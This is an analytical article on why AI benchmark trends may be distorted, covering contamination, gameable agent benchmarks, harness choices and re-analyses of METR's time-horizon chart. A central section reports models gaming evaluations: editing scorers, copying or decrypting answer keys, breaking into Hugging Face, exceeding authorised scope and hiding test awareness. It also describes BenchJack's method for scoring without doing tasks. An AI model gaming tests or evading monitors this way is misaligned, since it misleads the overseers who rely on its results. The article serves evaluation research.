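Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not disclose what the test contained or how other companies' models scored on it. Such a test may be free of contamination because it is secret, but nobody outside the company can check whether its tasks are sound or whether the developers tuned the model towards it.

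Leaderboards would also need to disclose how developers chose their entries. If a developer privately tests 27 equally good variants on Chatbot Arena and publishes the one with the highest score, that selection can inflate the score by about two standard errors. The votes for the published model would still look normal, so an auditor could detect the problem only by learning how many variants the developer had tested. To correct a trend, the auditor would need that number for each generation of models.

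### Passing without doing the task

Broader audits examine construct validity, or how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, by ddkang, describes a 43-item checklist that researchers derived from 17 agent benchmarks and applied to ten popular ones. Seven of the ten contained shortcuts or impossible tasks, and seven failed on outcome validity, meaning that a passing result did not reliably show that the agent had done the task. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, relies partly on a language model as judge, and that model made mistakes on questions as simple as whether 45 + 8 equals 63.

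Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, automated this kind of inspection at the University of California, Berkeley. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through three stages:

1. Work out how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks.
2. Search for eight known types of flaw, such as poor separation between the agent and the grader.
3. Write a program that gets the highest possible score without doing the tasks.

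BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and WebArena, and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. The program that earned each score had to run through the benchmark's official software and could use only information and actions available to a model during an ordinary test.

Many of these flaws can be repaired. Wang and colleagues also had the system alternate between attacking a benchmark and fixing the flaws it found. On four benchmarks without fundamental design faults, the share of tasks it could pass dishonestly fell from nearly 100% to under 10%. For WebArena and OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, the share fell to zero within three rounds, though a stronger attacker might still find a way to cheat.

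Evidence that a benchmark can be gamed does not show that a given score came from gaming. BenchJack looked for ways around the tasks, whereas a model in a normal evaluation is supposed to solve them. Like the worst-case bounds for reused test sets, the near-perfect scores indicate how much distortion is possible, but not how much has occurred. To measure the actual distortion, researchers would have to examine records of the original runs or test the same models on the original and repaired versions of a benchmark. If a model scored about the same on both versions, the flaws had little effect on its result.

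It is also hard to use audits of this kind to estimate the error in a trend's slope. A loophole that has been in a benchmark since its release does not affect the trend until models use it. If newer models are better at finding it, their scores rise faster than their ability at the intended tasks. An auditor who looks only at the benchmark cannot tell whether or when models began using the loophole.

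### How many benchmarks are saturated

A benchmark with sound tasks and secure grading can still saturate. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to count how often this happens. They began with 190 benchmarks named in 61 reports from major developers, added others from widely cited papers, and narrowed the list to 60 text benchmarks with usable leaderboards. Twenty-three researchers then recorded each benchmark's age, format, origin and other properties.

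They measured saturation by comparing the best score on a leaderboard, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and falls towards 0 as the difference grows. By this measure, nearly half of the benchmarks showed saturation.

That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the noise. The benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the usual formula the largest ones would hardly ever count as saturated. The researchers therefore replaced the number of questions with its square root. For a benchmark with 500 questions, where the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 75%, the formula then uses about 22 instead of 500. This raises the index from 0.03, which is low,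 to 0.85, a high level of saturation.

Their own check showed the same sensitivity, with only 18.3% of the benchmarks staying in the same category, out of five, when they switched to the full number of questions. The ranking of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. Their comparisons between types of benchmark are therefore more reliable than the overall count.

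In those comparisons, older benchmarks were more often saturated, and benchmarks assembled by experts lasted longer. Keeping the test data private made little difference. This is only weak evidence against leaks being the main reason benchmarks become saturated, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private.

Saturation can flatten a benchmark's trend well below 100% when some of its tasks are flawed, as 82 are in SWE-bench Verified. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the leading models score equally well but still below the highest achievable score. They concede that the two are often hard to tell apart because the highest achievable score is rarely known. Auditing the tasks that every model fails is one way to estimate it.

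### One model, two harnesses

Even with the same tasks and grader, a model's score can change a great deal with the harness, the agent software around the model. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of SWE-bench, depending on the harness. The gap is even larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

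In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, explains that it now tests models in two ways. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory features each developer built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

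| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon and the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which does not name the harness. The table lists the adapter scores for the OpenAI and Google models released that autumn, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness, but if the 97.7% is an adapter score, Claude trails by about 2 points with the adapter, and which model scores higher depends on the harness.

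GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $26,000 on the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter, so higher spending does not explain the higher scores with the adapter. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% on the standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter. The standard harness seems to test note-taking as well as puzzle-solving, since a model that writes poor notes has to work out the same rules again.

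OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about which result is right. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI argued that the official harness at the time had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its reasoning after each action and cutting off older context, which ChatGPT does not do. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons require a standardised approach without special settings for each provider, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's position makes sense for customers, who will use the model with its memory features. A standardised harness makes sense for comparing models, although it can still suit some better than others.

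For a trend, the greater danger is mixing scores from the standard harness and the adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the 99.9% score to declare the era of artificial general intelligence. In ARC Prize's results table, OpenAI's models rise from 7.78% in July, on the standard harness, to 99.95% in September, on the adapter. That is a gain of 92 points in eight weeks. On the standard harness alone, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large.

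The standard score then rose by almost 8 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapter score was already at its maximum. A chart that used the standard score for July and adapter scores from September would therefore exaggerate the first improvement and omit the second.

Better memory features are real progress, and a chart of what complete AI systems can do should include them, but the older models then need the best available harness too. OpenAI found that two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, which suggests that the starting point would then be well above 7.8%. The same problem can arise when an evaluator improves its own software. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so differences between scores from before and after that date can reflect the new harness as well as the new models, unless the older models are rerun.

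## Case reports of models cheating during tests

A model can inflate its score by exploiting the test, even when evaluators keep their questions secret and use the same harness for every model. The distortions described so far come mostly from developers, who choose the training data, the harness and the results to publish, but a model can cheat during a test without its developer intending it or even knowing about it.

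### How training can teach a model to seek the score

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program grades the attempts, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring ones more likely. If the program checks only the result, an attempt that fools it can score as high as an honest solution. Fooling the grading program is commonly called reward hacking, and METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that training reinforces it because it is an effective way to get reward.

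Training on hard tasks probably reinforces cheating most strongly. Suppose 2% of attempts on every training task get past the grader by a shortcut. If the model solves a task honestly 80% of the time, shortcuts make up about 2% of the successes that training reinforces. If it solves the task honestly only 1% of the time, they make up two-thirds.

The habit can then carry over to tests. METR points out that models get no reward for their scores on its tasks. But these tasks probably resemble reinforcement learning tasks more than they resemble the exercises that teach a model to follow its users' wishes.

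Ignorance of the rules does not explain all of the cheating. METR asked OpenAI's o3 whether one of its cheating plans was in line with what the user wanted, and the model answered no ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered yes. On one task, adding an instruction not to cheat made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs. People who took METR's tests had a financial reason to score well, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. However, they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

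In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded for METR that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

### METR's reports from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

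METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, its main collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. In some cases it changed the scoring program, and in others it copied an answer that the program had already computed. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring program, but the tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different.

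METR saw similar behaviour in o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but had not measured each model's rate. In the summer of 2025, an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped to find the cheating, but METR's *Progress Report* (2025) gives no rate.

METR added GPT-5.4 to its chart in April 2026. According to an AI-generated news summary by Smith, the model's time horizon was about 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure, and its higher score without that rule was due to gaming. The summary is weaker evidence than METR's own reports. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

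Testers other than METR have found cheating too. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers on the internet. METR's reports show most clearly how cheating can affect a capability chart.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's standard rule is to count detected cheating as failure, even if the attempt got a passing grade. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also calculated the 50% time horizon under two other rules. The last column of the table applies the same three rules to an invented model.

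| Treatment of cheated attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 10 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 34 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given | 256 hours |

The invented model attempts 20 one-hour tasks and 20 16-hour tasks. It passes 18 of the short tasks. Of the long ones, it passes eight honestly, passes seven by cheating and fails five. METR's curve has two adjustable numbers, the horizon and the steepness, so with only two task lengths the curve can match both success rates exactly.

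If the seven cheated tasks count as failures, the success rate falls from 90% on the one-hour tasks to 40% on the 16-hour tasks, and the curve crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If the seven count as successes, the rate on the 16-hour tasks is 75%. The curve is then much flatter and stays above 50% even at 16 hours, so the 50% horizon has to be extrapolated. The odds of success fall threefold, from 9:1 to 3:1, over the four doublings of task length from one hour to 16. If that trend continues, four more doublings bring the odds to even at 256 hours.

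Changing seven results out of 40 has therefore multiplied the horizon by 25. Seven changes among the short tasks, or in the middle of a long range of lengths, would usually matter far less. METR's collection has about 230 tasks, but few are long and none takes more than 30 hours, so an estimate of 270 hours comes from extending the curve well beyond any task that GPT-5.6 Sol attempted.

A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon even when nobody suspects cheating. METR (2026) recalculated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without its public tasks, which make up about 15% of the collection. The estimate fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on the five RE-Bench tasks. METR considered those scores legitimate.

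METR did not regard any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. The lowest depends on which cheating attempts METR detected and on its decision to count them as failures. Another figure excludes those attempts, which removed all the data for several informative long tasks and left an uncertainty interval whose upper end is almost 900 times its lower end. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

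METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It used scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. This is reasonable for a risk assessment, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it cannot also serve as evidence for it.

The choice of rule can affect a chart more than a year of progress does. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 16 to 32 months at the doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months that METR's data have given. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had added to its chart four months earlier, but below Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which it added in May. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore set no record under one rule, while under another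 its horizon would be more than twenty times that of Claude Opus 4.6.

METR publishes a model's time horizon only when it trusts the estimate. This keeps the least reliable measurements off the chart, but it can also exclude the models that cheat most, so the remaining points may make time horizons look easier to measure than they are.

OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's account before publication. METR says the two informally understood that the review was for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

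### Missed cheating and lost successes

METR's rule can only remove the cheating that reviewers find. In 2025, METR compared two ways of finding cheating in RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It inspected unusually high scores, and it had a language model read the records. Of the five known cases, both methods found two, only the language model found another two, and only the inspection of high scores found the fifth. METR concluded that its counts might be substantially too low, though it thought a better monitor was feasible.

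Missing even a few cases of cheating can raise a model's estimated horizon. If reviewers had caught only five of the invented model's seven cheated tasks, it would have appeared to pass half of the long tasks, and its estimate would have been 16 hours instead of 10.

Some cases are also hard to classify. In one programming task, agents often assumed that the answers were stored within reach and wrote code to read them, but no answers were stored. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because the model had probably learned the behaviour in training, but conceded that it was unclear whether this was really cheating.

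The rule can also make a score too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Evidence comes from BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that Anthropic's model recognised that it was taking a test, worked out which one and obtained the answers.

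Anthropic later improved its search for unintended solutions and found 11 that it had missed in one configuration of Claude Opus 4.6. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as failures would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. When Anthropic reran 11 such questions with Claude Sonnet 4.6, that model still got five right.

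In these two small samples, the models could answer 13 of the 22 questions without help. If the invented model could also have solved four of the seven tasks it cheated on without cheating, its true horizon would be about 30 hours, three times the estimate under METR's rule. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.6 Sol could have solved a similar share. Looking up a fact is very different from a day of programming, and a model may cheat on long tasks because it cannot do them. Closing each loophole and rerunning the affected tasks, as Anthropic did, would show how many the model can solve.

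How much cheating distorts a benchmark result depends on which tasks it affects as well as how often it occurs. Even a striking case can have little effect on a BrowseComp score. The benchmark has more than a thousand equally weighted questions, so a dozen dishonest answers change the score by about one point at most. On METR's chart, however, a dozen dishonest passes on the longest tasks could multiply a model's time horizon.

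If newer models cheat more and reviewers miss a constant share of the cheating, the missed cases make the measured capability trend too steep. Counting the detected cases as failures has the opposite effect, because it leaves out more of the newer models' real ability. Which effect is larger depends on how many cases reviewers miss and how many of the detected tasks the models could have solved without cheating. METR's published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol include neither number.

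### Why the cases do not give a trend in cheating

METR's reports from o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that cheating has become more common, but they do not measure the increase. METR changed its detection methods over this period, and a better search finds more cases even if models behave the same. METR says prompts and task wording can also affect the rate of cheating, although the extra instructions it tried on o3 made little difference.

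Larger collections of cases have the same limitation. The Decoder describes a May 2026 METR report that documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI deliberately acted against their users' intentions. To calculate a rate from such a list, researchers would need to know how many runs the companies searched and how thoroughly.

A single model's rate of misconduct depends heavily on the situation. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat real coding tasks from its employees, about 1 in 400 ended with something a reasonable user would strongly object to, Transformer reports. In a later test with difficult or impossible tasks, the same model went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The two tests count different kinds of misconduct, and OpenAI ran the second without the safeguards it uses in its products, but neither figure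 represents the model's behaviour in general.

GPT-6 Astra, the successor, never went beyond its target in that second test. If cheating on benchmarks fell as sharply, charts would become more accurate again, and any inflation in the older model's score would make the newer model's improvement look too small. But OpenAI designed the test itself, after the Hugging Face incident, and the result concerns exceeding an authorised scope rather than raising a benchmark score.

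A low rate of detected cheating is also ambiguous. METR warned in 2025 that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Reading a model's reasoning may not resolve the ambiguity, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested, which could mean that it recognised fewer tests or that it recognised them without mentioning it.

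Comparing generations would require the same tasks, prompts and harness for every model. Evaluators could also leave a known loophole in some tasks and have the software record each use, so that the count would not depend on what the model wrote or how well a reviewer read it.

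## Statistical re-analyses of the time-horizon chart

A model's time horizon on METR's chart can change because of cheating, but it also depends on which tasks METR includes, how long people took to complete them, and which curve is fitted to the model's successes and failures. METR publishes its data, so outsiders have recalculated the chart under other assumptions, and METR's own staff have done the same.

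### From 7 months to 3.6

METR's headline doubling time was about 7 months in March 2025, 4.3 months in January 2026 and 3.6 months in November 2026. These figures cover different periods and different tasks, so the two drops may not mean that progress sped up twice.

The original set had 170 tasks. In January 2026, METR added 73, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly to fix confusing instructions, faulty grading and easy loopholes. Of the 228 tasks in the new set, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. The table shows the doubling times, in days, that METR calculated from each set.

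| Models included | Old set (170 tasks) | New set (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

METR did not rerun the oldest models, so the new set's figure for 2019 onwards includes their old results.

The doubling time gets shorter down both columns, so recent models improved faster than earlier ones on both sets of tasks. Shortening the doubling time from the original 196 days to the newer 131 days means going from 1.9 doublings a year to 2.8. The later starting date accounts for a little over a third of that increase, and the new tasks account for most of the rest.

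Changing the tasks can alter the slope of the trend as well as its level. On the new tasks, the estimated horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The doubling time between these two models therefore fell from 5.2 months to 3.6. Their estimates changed the most of any models, so the pair exaggerates the effect.

The new set soon became too easy as well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR began to warn that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

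Kinniment and colleagues published the next revision in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added open-ended tasks that require judgement and tasks that METR expects to take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take people about one working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

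The new headline figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's estimates of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The drop from 4.3 months is therefore weak evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR's original set had only 14 tasks. METR had also published a short description of each task in the larger collection it drew on. Most tasks in this range were cybersecurity challenges or machine-learning exercises, so a developer could easily generate similar ones for training. Developers have commercial reasons to train these skills, and the post does not accuse them of aiming at the chart, but such training could raise the horizon as much as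 deliberate gaming.

With so few tasks, an estimate can also be oddly low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It failed all six tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, most of which came from cybersecurity contests. The post's author suspects that Anthropic avoided training the model in these skills because they are dangerous.

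These 14 tasks could inflate a model's measured horizon by a large but limited amount. Suppose a model's success rate drops straight from 100% to 0% at its horizon. If its true horizon is one hour and training on similar exercises lets it pass all 14 tasks, its measured horizon becomes four hours. That is two doublings, or 14 months of progress at the original rate. To keep the trend too steep for years, developers would have to inflate results on longer and longer tasks as their models reached them. They could do this without intending to game the chart, because they also want their models to handle longer tasks.

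The post also questions whether task length predicts difficulty beyond the shortest tasks, which take people less than a minute. When a reader excluded those tasks, each doubling of task length lowered the average success rate by 7.6 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the full set, but the share of variation explained by task length fell from 83% to 51%. Kwa and colleagues had made a similar check of the trend. Without the shortest tasks, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019.

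### Exposed solutions and slow testers

In his article for Transformer, Nathan Witkin objects that models may have seen many of the answers. He matched 35 groups of tasks in METR's original set to contamination risk ratings from an earlier paper. Eleven groups had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a lower count of tasks with public instructions and solutions, 34 of the 228 in the current set. When METR left these out, most models' horizons rose or fell by only 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. If leaked solutions had caused the rise in time horizons, newer models should generally lose more than older ones, and only one clearly did. The check does not rule out gains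 from training on tasks that resemble METR's private ones.

Witkin mainly objects to the times METR recorded for humans. METR recruited its testers mostly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest. Most testers could not expect the speed bonus, so Witkin argues that they earned more by working slowly. He also cites METR's finding that its own engineers fixed problems in METR's code 5 to 18 times faster than outside testers did.

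The engineers already knew that code, whereas METR says its times represent how long a new employee or a freelancer with little background knowledge would take. Whether the times are too long therefore depends on whose work the horizon is meant to measure. A five-hour horizon for a freelancer might be less than one hour for someone who knows the project.

A constant error would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Witkin thinks the error probably varies, because expertise may save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Correcting for this would reduce the time estimates most for the longest tasks and make the trend shallower.

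But some of his own evidence suggests a steeper trend. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks appear up to four times as long as they are, and it probably matters much less on long ones. Removing it would lower the horizons of older models most, making the trend steeper.

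ErnestScribbler's variants changed the doubling time by less than 10%. ErnestScribbler also treated failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Even if the oldest models gained 28% and the newest 47%, the difference would add only a fifth of a doubling over the whole trend.

ErnestScribbler could not test from the data whether better testers had taken the harder tasks. If they had, the times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true trend would be steeper than METR's. Witkin's argument about expertise implies the opposite, so even the direction of this error is uncertain.

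Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, described its limits in a January 2026 note for METR. Kwa did not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Using an ordinary average of the human times instead of the geometric mean would raise them by about 25%. Kwa still trusts the long-run slope because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so only very large errors in the human times would change it much.

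This argument is stronger for the long trend than for the recent one. A factor of 10,000 is 13.3 doublings. If the human times were accurate for the shortest tasks but three times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between, correcting them would remove 1.6 doublings and lengthen the doubling time by about 14%. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.6, however, the horizon grew only about 200-fold, or 7.7 doublings, so a threefold error over that range would lengthen the doubling time by 26%. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham similarly said that METR could be misjudging the acceleration in 2025 because it had not measured human times for most of the long tasks.

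Witkin also objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they require no cooperation, rarely punish a single mistake and take place in settings that seldom change on their own. Kwa and colleagues had rated tasks for such differences from real work, and no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half. Poorer performance on messy tasks shortens the time horizon for realistic work, but it affects the slope of the trend only if the performance gap between clean and messy tasks changes over time.

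METR says in its FAQ that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons. In a reply to a reader on Transformer, Witkin objected that many of the human times in that comparison were guesses and that developers also train heavily for those benchmarks. If the benchmarks all share the same errors, their agreement is weak support for the trend.

### The choice of curve

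METR's standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter everywhere, which can lengthen the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

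A mistake in METR's software had a similar effect. Until March 2026, the software penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting this reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models, so the trend had been slightly too steep.

METR tried eleven other ways to fit the data. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The method that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit gave every model's curve the same steepness.

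Errors in the human times also affect the fit. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its staff's estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest therefore probably only seem long because a tester was slow or an estimate was too high. This is another case of regressional Goodhart, and it makes the best models' horizons too long. METR's rough correction lowers them by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

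Fithian questioned another assumption, that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. One version of the new analysis replaces METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve that joins several smooth pieces:

log-odds of success = α − β · f(log t)

Here α is the model's ability, t is the time a human takes to do the task, β is a steepness shared by all models, and f is the spline, which converts human time into difficulty. If f were a straight line, the formula would be METR's curve with a shared steepness.

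Across 228 tasks and 26 models, f was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task was therefore hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one, which explains why the step from 3 to 30 minutes was so easy. The spline models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, choosing a spline over a straight line made almost no difference.

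Fithian does not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and the flat stretch cannot explain the recent acceleration. By early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, which is beyond the flat stretch. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year later, a doubling every 3.3 months in the range where the spline is nearly straight. If anything, the flat stretch makes progress before 2025 look faster than it was, so ability may have accelerated more sharply since then than the chart suggests.

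The data end at 30 hours, and Fithian warns that the relationship between human time and task difficulty could become flat or steep beyond that. If it is flat across some of the longer tasks METR has since added, the horizon would grow quickly with little gain in ability.

The shape of the trend is also hard to tell. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends that matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss considers METR's method good enough to get the main result right, but argues that its 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten. METR's own alternatives changed them by at most a factor of two, so the 80% figures are much less certain than the 50% ones.

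The slope depends on the definition of the horizon. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, who also failed more often on longer tasks. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The faster growth probably comes partly from defining the new horizon as the point where the model's curve crosses the human one. If the two curves are nearly parallel, a small improvement in the model moves the crossing point a long way. The human curve is also a doubtful standard, since Kwa says testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

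### Is the growth in capability exponential?

The claim that capability grows exponentially requires a scale with a true zero as well as equal units. Lewis, who argues that AI capability has no scale with even equal units, uses METR's chart to illustrate the problem. If capability were proportional to the time horizon in hours, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (just over 5 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be larger than all earlier progress in AI. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is slightly more than one doubling. The data cannot show which scale better represents ability.

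The exponential shape comes partly from how METR's task lengths are spaced. If tasks were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, the range would cover 16.7 doublings, and each doubling would contain about 6% of the tasks. A model that passed 56% of the tasks instead of 50% would then have roughly doubled its horizon. If models gained 6 percentage points every seven months, their scores would rise linearly while their horizons grew exponentially.

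METR's real data behave similarly. *How to game the METR plot* reproduces the trend using only each model's overall accuracy, not which tasks it passed. Fithian found that the models' ability scores, before conversion into human time, were almost identical to METR's horizons after rescaling (R² = 0.996).

The post goes too far in concluding that the trend follows almost automatically from METR's choice of curve. As a METR employee replied in the comments, many other curves produce the same exponential trend. Fithian adds that the release dates play no part in fitting the curves. The method turns a 6-point gain into a doubling of the time horizon, but it does not cause models to gain 6 points every seven months.

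It is reasonable to say that the time horizon is growing exponentially, because hours of human work have a true zero and equal units. This does not imply that capability is growing exponentially, since a 16-hour task does not necessarily require twice as much ability as an 8-hour one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index seems to offer a separate check, since it doesn't use human completion times. It can also compare models that have never taken the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. With a steepness of 1, the index's formula puts them two units apart. If B then scores 50% on a harder benchmark with the same steepness, and model C scores 73%, C is one unit above B and three above A.

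The index's formula has the same form as METR's, with capability C in place of the logarithm of the horizon and difficulty D in place of the logarithm of task length. A steady rise on the index corresponds to exponential growth on METR's chart, and Lewis describes the two as essentially the same picture on different scales. The index has no true zero, so it cannot have a meaningful doubling time. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the scale and 150 on the current one.

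The index's units are equal only if the logistic curve it assumes is right. The table shows three equal steps on that curve and how large they would be on two other S-shaped curves. The normal curve has thinner tails than the logistic, and the Cauchy curve, one of the alternatives METR tried for its horizons, has much thicker ones. The first step in each column is set to 1.

| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Normal curve | Cauchy curve |
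|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 73% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 73% to 88% | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| 88% to 95% | 1 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

If four successive models had these scores, progress would be steady on the first curve, slowing on the second and accelerating on the third. The real index is less sensitive to the choice of curve because it covers benchmarks of many difficulties. Most models score in the middle range of at least one benchmark, where the curves differ less. Lewis accepts that the choice would not change the broad picture.

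Lewis is more concerned that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If new benchmarks cover increasingly narrow ranges of ability, small improvements could produce large changes in score. The index corrects for this by estimating each benchmark's steepness, but this works only if scores on all benchmarks follow a curve of the same shape.

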